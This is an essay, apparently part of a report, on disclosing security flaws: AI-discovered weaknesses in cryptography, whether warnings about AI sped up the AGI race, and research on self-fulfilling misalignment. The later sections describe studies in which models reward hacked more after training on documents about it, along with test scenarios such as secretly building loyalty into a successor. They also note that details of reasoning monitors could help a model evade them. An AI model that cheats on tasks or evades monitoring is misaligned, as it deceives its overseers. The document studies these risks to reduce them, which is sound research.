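Under full disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw publishes it immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Supporters say this forces the software's maker to act and lets users protect themselves in the meantime. Under secrecy, the researcher tells nobody, or tells only the maker. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker first and the public learns of the flaw after a deadline. The deadline matters because a company that can keep a flaw quiet forever has little reason to spend money fixing it.

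Researchers can also sell the flaws they find. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) gives prices of $5,000 to $250,000 for a flaw that nobody else knows about. Some buyers pay in instalments that stop once a fix appears.

The usual fix is a patch, an update that replaces the faulty code. A patch protects people who install it from that flaw, but it may leave those who don't worse off than before, because attackers can study it to learn what it corrects. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study of 8.4 million computers and 1,593 flaws, found that typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch by the time attack code appeared. Some owners believed they had installed it, but a second copy of the faulty code remained on the machine.

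### How attackers respond

Bilge and Dumitras studied "zero-day" attacks, which use a flaw before it becomes public. Their employer, the security company Symantec, kept records of programs that people had downloaded onto 11 million computers since 2008. Once antivirus software could recognise the files that exploited a flaw, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for the same files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 whose early use nobody had previously reported. The attacks lasted 312 days on average.

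After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times. The top of that range probably exaggerates the change, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, and because the starting numbers were tiny. Eight of the flaws had reached three computers or fewer. But the 312 days before disclosure support disclosing flaws, because throughout that time the victims had no patch and didn't know they needed one.

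In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang had less data but included a comparison group. They used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no real users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. They picked 328 flaws at random and counted the attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret.

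They reported that disclosure added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer, and that patching a known flaw removed 0.48. Both figures seem to rest on an arithmetic error, because the calculation treats a fall in attacks on published flaws, from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two of the periods, as a rise. Recalculated from the paper's own averages, disclosure adds about 0.27 attacks a day and patching a known flaw makes almost no difference. The effect of disclosure disappears if the first week, when secret flaws happened to attract many attacks, is excluded. A separate regression in the paper, which allows for differences between flaws, puts the effect of disclosure at 0.11 attacks a day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so the study is weak evidence for a small increase.

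The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published if a patch was available, and 40 days if one wasn't. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that patches help attackers. That is plausible, although flaws with an immediate patch may also have been in more popular software.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also found that attacks spread faster and more widely after full disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws attackers began to use only after disclosure, 42% were in use within 30 days. Disclosure probably leads to more attacks, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

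### Faster patches and more attacks

Arora, Telang and two other colleagues also found that early disclosure led software companies to release patches sooner. In the version of their study published in 2010, disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. Telang and another co-author found that companies lose market value when a flaw in their products becomes public, which gives them a financial reason to hurry.

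More attacks and faster patches can both follow from the same disclosure, and users care about how many attacks succeed:

**successful attacks = attempts × share of computers still unprotected**

Suppose attackers already know about a flaw and make 10 attempts a day. If the flaw stays secret for 300 days, they succeed 3,000 times. Full disclosure raises the attempts to 100 a day but gets a patch out in 20 days. With coordinated disclosure, the company takes 60 days to release a patch, and the attempts rise to 100 a day only when it comes out.

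| Successful attacks in 300 days (all numbers invented) | 95% install the patch at once | 50% install the patch at once |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, no patch | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Full disclosure | 3,400 | 16,000 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 1,800 | 12,600 |

Coordinated disclosure does better than full disclosure in both columns, but it does better than secrecy only if more than 90% of users install the patch. Automatic updates may therefore matter as much as the disclosure policy.

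The example also assumes that attackers already know about the flaw. If they don't, secrecy does no harm until somebody else finds it, which used to take a long time. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes RAND's analysis of more than 200 such flaws. They stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders had only about a 5.7% chance per year of finding a given one. That low chance is a decent reason to keep quiet about a flaw that no attacker has found.

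### What AI changes

Attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws quickly even before they had capable AI. In 2004, the Witty worm appeared less than 48 hours after the disclosure of the flaw it used. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes a later honeypot study in six countries, in which networks of hijacked computers began using newly published attack code within days or weeks.

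AI will probably shorten these delays. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program researchers had tried it on. A model that can do this without help should be able to work backwards from a patch even more easily. People are also struggling to check and repair flaws as fast as models find them.

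In June 2026 intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, warned of AI-powered attacks and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar prediction in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These are forecasts, some from companies that sell protection, and they don't measure how much sooner attackers now use a disclosed flaw. But if AI makes flaws easy to find, RAND's figure of 5.7% a year and much of the case for secrecy are out of date.

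### HAWK

HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break most signature methods now in use. They had entered it in a competition held by NIST, the American standards agency. Experts had examined it for two years, and nobody was using it yet.

Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

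Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it in full, including working code, on 28 July. An independent cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so their decision was less sudden than it looked. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like this one by running the code.

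Publishing in full was clearly right, because HAWK had no users to harm and the competition existed to find such weaknesses. But the benefit may have been modest. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week. If that person had not seen Anthropic's paper, the flaw would have become known almost as soon without AI.

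In its July post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in encryption already in use. A little over four months later, it announced that its own researchers had found such a flaw.

### The December warning

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers) were unaffected.

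Part of this was already public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited discoveries by AI companies and described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a separate statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

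The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In the passage Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA was describing the new discoveries and quantum computers together. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A document that must stay secret until 2045 is therefore at risk now, even if nobody can decrypt it for another ten years.

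British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use and saw "no immediate threat". Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported for Axios in *The world is not ending*. Bitcoin was an obvious worry because its owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, an older kind of mathematics that the companies had neither named nor ruled out. Its price fell sharply, Bloomingbit reported. On 5 December it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The Financial Times reported that the findings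 do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard in online finance. A more specific official statement might have prevented some of the alarm, but attackers would also have learned from it where to look.

### The argument over pausing research

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

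They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published that week, she argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

The case supports her, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. But both are American companies at the frontier of AI, so this doesn't show that a less advanced rival would have found the weaknesses as quickly. The companies also have a commercial interest in her conclusion. A pause might give defenders some time, and they now gain less from research on the old algorithms because they already know to replace them.

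If everyone is about to depend on the replacement post-quantum standards, though, somebody friendly should attack them first, as Anthropic did with HAWK. Green said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). A pause that also covered the new standards could leave a flaw for an adversary to find after everyone had switched.

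### What a warning without details gives away

The announcement included no algorithm or method, but attackers still learned from it that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, and that advanced AI models can find them. Knowing that a search will succeed makes it much easier to justify the expense. Attackers also learned that the post-quantum standards are not affected, which narrows the search to older algorithms. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, narrowed it further by telling people on social media to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed replacing. Georgy Flerov had much less information in 1942, when he inferred an atomic bomb project from missing journal articles.

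These clues would hardly help an ordinary criminal. They are most useful to governments and companies with powerful models of their own, and some of these organizations were surely studying the same algorithms already. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, so the risk will probably grow even if the companies keep their secret.

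Defenders could act without knowing the details, which is unusual. A software patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, but an organisation that switches to post-quantum cryptography reveals nothing about what is wrong with its old system. The new standards were already public, and the advice to adopt them is the same whichever older algorithm is weak. Too many organisations had to switch for officials to warn them all privately. A public warning that withheld the details was therefore probably the best choice, although the mixed messages of 2 December made it worse than necessary.

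When a warning is vague, however, an organisation with thousands of systems can't tell which to replace first. Outside cryptographers can't check the claim as they checked the attack on HAWK, so they have to trust the two companies and the officials the companies briefed. A new algorithm also can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, which will become readable if the old encryption fails.

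## Whether warnings about AI have added to the danger

For decades people have warned that machines much more intelligent than humans might escape human control. Some of those who took the idea most seriously later founded companies to build such machines, and these companies now lead the field. Critics also say that warnings about AI drew governments into a race. A newer worry is that the warnings may teach AI models to misbehave, because the text that models learn from includes many descriptions of dangerous AI. The evidence is stronger for some of these charges than for others.

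### The founding of DeepMind

Most of the warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, has argued since the early 2000s that such a system could quickly become far more intelligent than its makers and kill everyone. His institute helped run the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference about the future of AI, with support from the investor Peter Thiel.

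Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the summit in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London. They met Thiel through the event, and his firm became one of their first large investors. Legg himself ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century in 2011. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few respectable people would discuss the idea, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot reprinted the remark and interpreted it as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on companies like Altman's. Two months before the post, Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met.

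Altman was probably exaggerating to annoy a critic, but his claim about DeepMind fits the known facts. Still, the summit mainly gave two unknown founders access to Thiel, a rich man. He may have invested because he thought AGI would be powerful, or because he liked the founders, and they could have met him just as well at a conference where no one mentioned danger.

### Musk, Altman and OpenAI

OpenAI's origins are easier to trace because Elon Musk, who helped found it, later sued it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost definitely wasn't, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI".

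A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory aim to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The two men had also discussed a public letter on regulation. Altman thought it best to get the laboratory going before he released the letter.

At the trial in April 2026, Musk gave his account of why OpenAI exists. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk also said he had taken his fears to President Obama in 2015, and that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*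 (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit.

Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so he had a reason to stress how much safety had mattered to him. The emails are better evidence because he wrote them before the quarrel, and they partly support him. But they also contain much about beating DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. He guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

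General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could have written that sentence in 1944. Musk's co-founders shared the fear. According to The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the trial, one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later wrote to him: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was, unfortunately, in Hassabis's hands. DeepMind had not built AGI by then, and OpenAI later overtook it in language models.

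The rivalry affected OpenAI's decisions from the beginning. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to announce $100 million in funding, but Musk told him to say $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000.

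In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, also warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away might "increase the risk to the world", because publishing would not solve the safety problem. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup", and the objection did not make the founders reconsider building the laboratory.

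So fear of AI did help to create OpenAI, but it was mostly fear that someone else would control AI. The founders saw AI as a danger to everyone, decided that nobody could prevent it, and concluded, as Conant had in 1941, that they had to build it first. Ambition surely played a part too. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and it did not settle who had betrayed the mission.

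### Anthropic, and a wider version of the charge

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its earlier ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. They wanted a company at the frontier of AI that took safety more seriously. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Some of DeepMind's founders and backers feared careless AI development. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, and Anthropic's were uneasy about OpenAI. Each group could reasonably think it would be more careful than the last, but each added a well-funded competitor and gave the existing ones a reason to hurry.

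The philosopher Émile Torres, who once belonged to the movement concerned with existential risk, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the people who fear AGI and the people building it share an ideology, in which superintelligent machines will bring either utopia or extinction. They argue that this ideology started the race to build AGI. On their view, the warnings and the sales talk come from the same belief that AI will be enormously powerful.

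This explains quite well why small groups set out to build AGI when most computer scientists thought the goal was silly. It is a much weaker explanation for Google, Microsoft and Meta, which supplied much of the money and computers and had ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

The best reply to Torres is that important advances in AI did not depend on anyone fearing it. In 2012, a neural network built by researchers in Toronto beat every other program in an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, running on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. The next year, Google hired the researchers and Facebook opened an AI laboratory. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

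The OpenAI emails contain some good evidence of commercial demand for AI researchers. In February 2016 Brockman listed what other companies were offering them. Facebook had made one of OpenAI's founders a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher $800,000. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. OpenAI, then a two-month-old charity, may have pushed pay up a little, but companies wouldn't offer this much only to hurt it.

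The case that warnings somewhat sped up AI development rests mainly on OpenAI. It bet earlier than its rivals on making language models very large, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT while Google had yet to release its own similar chatbots. Other companies then rushed to catch up. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer, although it had the design, the chips and much of the talent.

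A rough way to estimate the warnings' contribution is:

**expected months added = chance that the laboratory would not otherwise have existed × months of progress lost without it**

Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without the warnings, and that its absence would have delayed the field by 12 months. In expectation, the warnings then sped up the field by about seven months. With a 20% chance and a three-month delay, they sped it up by less than three weeks. Both sets of numbers are invented, and both seem defensible. A speedup of several years looks too high, since so many companies were already working on the same methods.

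Better evidence probably exists in private files. Memos by DeepMind's first investors would show whether fear, profit or the founders' talent persuaded them to invest. Google's plans from 2020 to 2022 would show when it meant to train larger models and release a chatbot. Early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could say where they would have worked instead. If most of them would have done much the same research at Google, the warnings affected where researchers worked more than how soon the field advanced.

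It may also matter who employs AI researchers. Someone who fears AI may prefer that worried people run the leading laboratories, even if that brings advanced AI a few months sooner. That argument depends on whether worried people behave differently from others once they are competing, and the salary war of 2015 suggests they may not.

### Doom as advertising

A related complaint is that talk of doom is a form of advertising. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that the rhetoric diverts attention and regulation toward systems that don't exist yet and away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and automated weapons.

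The emails support a modest version of this, in which the mission helped OpenAI recruit. Musk wrote of the public launch that "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Altman was pleased that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The Facebook researcher on $800,000 was close to accepting an OpenAI offer worth about $300,000. He may have had other reasons, but the appeal to conscience seems to have helped persuade him to consider a large pay cut, about half a million dollars a year.

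But advertising is a weak explanation for why people warn about AI. Yudkowsky was warning about AGI years before anyone had a product to sell. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction were independent of the industry. Companies have also successfully promoted AI by dismissing fears about it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and told developers to "choose hope over fear", and Facebook had no trouble hiring.

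A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement, because listeners decide which part to act on. An investor who hears that a technology could transform or destroy the world may well focus on the prospect of transformation. If Noema's complaint about distraction is right, the warnings also hurt people harmed by present-day systems, but this distraction doesn't make a future catastrophe more likely.

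### Two kinds of warning to governments

Governments have heard shared-danger warnings, that the makers of AI may lose control of it, and rival-ahead warnings, that another country will develop it first. Warnings about lost control also involve rivals, because a machine that could take over the world would be very useful to a government that kept control of it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Altman both read, is mainly about the difficulty of control, but it also argues that the first project to succeed might gain a decisive advantage over all the others.

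Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined a warning about AGI with a call to invest in it in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he published in June 2024. He expected AGI soon, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise its importance, and thought the survival of the free world depended on the outcome. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computers and power stations. Transformer reports that he then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and that it was said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

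Aschenbrenner treated the risk of losing control of AI as a further reason to be ahead, because a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly, that the United States could then force or persuade China to accept its terms without intolerable losses, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration intends to do so. They also note that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American dictator as easily as a Chinese one.

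The disagreement is about the danger from a country's own project, which is one quantity in the calculation that governments faced with nuclear weapons. Suppose the expected loss from letting a rival get there first is 50 and building costs 10. If the country's own superintelligence would probably escape, the danger might be 60, and the country should hold back because the cost and danger of building total 70. If a lead would let its engineers reduce the danger to 10, the total would be only 20, and the country should build. A warning about lost control therefore restrains a government only if officials believe it applies to their own engineers.

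Katja Grace makes a similar point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). Grace accepts that the companies and countries are hurrying, but says that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer, whereas the winner of an arms race at least benefits.

### The language of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat talk of an AI race as a danger in itself. They distinguished its risks from those of an actual race, and argued that both the talk and the race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or increase the risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also concluded that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". If that is right, a false belief in a race can produce a real one, as in Merton's account of two governments whose belief that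 war is inevitable helps cause it.

American officials have since adopted the language, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and Transformer document. Chinese plans read rather differently.

| Document | What it says about AGI or a race |
|---|---|
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, report to Congress, 2024 | Recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" |
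| China's AI+ Initiative, 2025 | Mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and concentrates on using AI across the economy |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Spending, like the official plans, supports that conclusion. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had also made no concerted effort to gather the country's scarce computing power into one project, as a national programme to build AGI would require. However, official plans may not reveal what a government is doing in secret, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

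Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now goes further and argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. He may understate how much the two countries have come to compete since 2022, when Washington began restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

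### Who drew the governments in?

People worried about catastrophe had some part in those restrictions. Transformer, drawing on research by its reporter with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, says that the Biden administration's chip policy rested partly on the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Jason Matheny, one of the officials involved, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded research on mirror life, also funded two of the institutes that shaped the policy. Transformer's criticism is more credible because Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

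The effect of the restrictions is hard to judge. They may have slowed China, leaving more time for safety, as some supporters hoped. They may also have persuaded Chinese leaders that AI was a contest and encouraged the country to make its own chips.

Most talk of an AI race, however, came from people with other aims. American alarm began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. The Air Force had similar reasons to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles in 1960.

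Rhetoric about competition with China has been especially useful to opponents of AI regulation. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that America should beat China by innovating rather than by copying European rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use national security in this way to justify giving up safeguards at home. They would probably have made this argument even without Yudkowsky's warnings.

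Several of Trump's advisers also reject the idea behind the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For officials like him, winning means that the world buys American chips and software. Since they don't believe in AGI, fear of it can't have shaped their policy much.

Some people have warned both about losing the AI race and about the dangers of racing. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt wrote that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned in 2021 about China's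 progress. People who read both warnings might understandably act on the simpler one, that America must win.

There is a little direct evidence that talk of an AI race does harm. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it describes the kind of effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. UK experts in a 2026 Cambridge University essay collection also warned that the arms-race framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

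The harm can still be repaired. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks about AI. Warnings about losing control of AI probably contributed less to the rivalry than commercial lobbying and ordinary distrust between great powers. Warnings that China would win contributed more than warnings about losing control, and some of the people who gave them, like Aschenbrenner, had learned from the literature on loss of control how much the winner stood to gain.

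### How text about dangerous AI could make AI dangerous

The last charge has no equivalent in the earlier history of technology, because Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs could not change how the molecules behaved. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and on pairs of better and worse ones, so that it behaves as a helpful assistant.

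During pretraining, a language model learns how texts usually continue. In stories and essays, an AI that is about to be switched off often resists. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may use such patterns to predict how an AI assistant behaves. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that warnings about AI might in this way help cause what they describe. He called the problem self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

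Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and then compare remedies on small models. He urged the large companies to apply whatever worked. But in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

Researchers at Anthropic had already found something similar on a smaller scale. In early 2025 they trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. The models then cheated more, even though the documents contained no examples of reward hacking. Training on documents that described Claude as unlikely to reward hack reduced cheating. Ordinary post-training then removed the most severe cheating.

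### The pretraining experiment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test from the beginning of training. The language models it tested were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and only the text about AI differed between models.

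The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which discarded about 9% of the main collection. They trained a third on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs choose to do harm, and a fourth on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs face similar temptations and behave well. The invented documents, which included news stories, research papers and film plots, made up about 1% of the training text.

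The researchers then tested each model on 4,174 short scenarios. Each scenario offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI with its own goals. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly build in loyalty to itself. Another AI model had written the scenarios from well-known books, articles and interviews about AI safety. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, based on textbooks, tested whether what the models had learned from the documents carried over to new situations.

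| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects how a model answers, but the evidence that warnings do harm is much weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Extra stories of harmful AI raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points on the scenarios they covered and made no difference on new ones. Even the model trained on those stories scored about 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random. That average could hide strong preferences that cancel out, but it doesn't show a consistent preference for harm.

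The effect looks weaker still after post-training, when the model trained on extra documents about harmful AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The benefit of good examples lasted longer. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

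However, harmful documents had a lasting effect when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining. Developers tend to save their better text for that stage, so it could matter whether they include serious essays about AI risk in it.

The added documents about harmful AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 4 billion words. That equals 400,000 essays of 10,000 words each, in a collection far smaller than the ones leading companies use. One more warning would have no measurable effect, but all such writing together might, and the result for the filtered model is the best evidence that it does. However, the filter removed novels, film plots and ordinary AI news along with the warnings, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings.

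Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their models chose between two written options, which is very different from sabotaging a real project, and were too weak for more realistic tests. Each training run was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training was simpler than that of the leading companies and aimed mostly at preventing misuse rather than scheming. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general.

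### Do the remedies require silence?

Some people have suggested that those who write about misaligned AI should keep their work away from the programs that collect training data. This is harmless, but one writer's work makes little difference, and the writers most willing to do it are not the ones who write films about killer robots. Asking everyone to stop writing about misaligned AI would do serious harm, because people need to discuss a danger in order to reduce it. A company can choose what goes into a model's training data without restricting what the public reads.

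The simplest control is to filter the training data. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices in the experiment, but it also removed a great deal of harmless text, and a model trained without any text about AIs deceiving their makers may handle such a situation badly when it arises. Tice and colleagues would reserve filtering for especially harmful material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored.

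Adding good examples worked better and did not require removing anything. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a company could apply the method to a model it had already partly trained. The models lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works on the largest models, or that its benefit lasts through the much longer post-training they receive.

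The method also depends on people having written about the danger. The documents that worked best often describe an AI that considers deceiving its makers or seizing resources, and then decides against it. To produce them, the researchers began with scenarios from books and articles by people who had warned about AI.

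## What warnings about AI have done to reduce the danger

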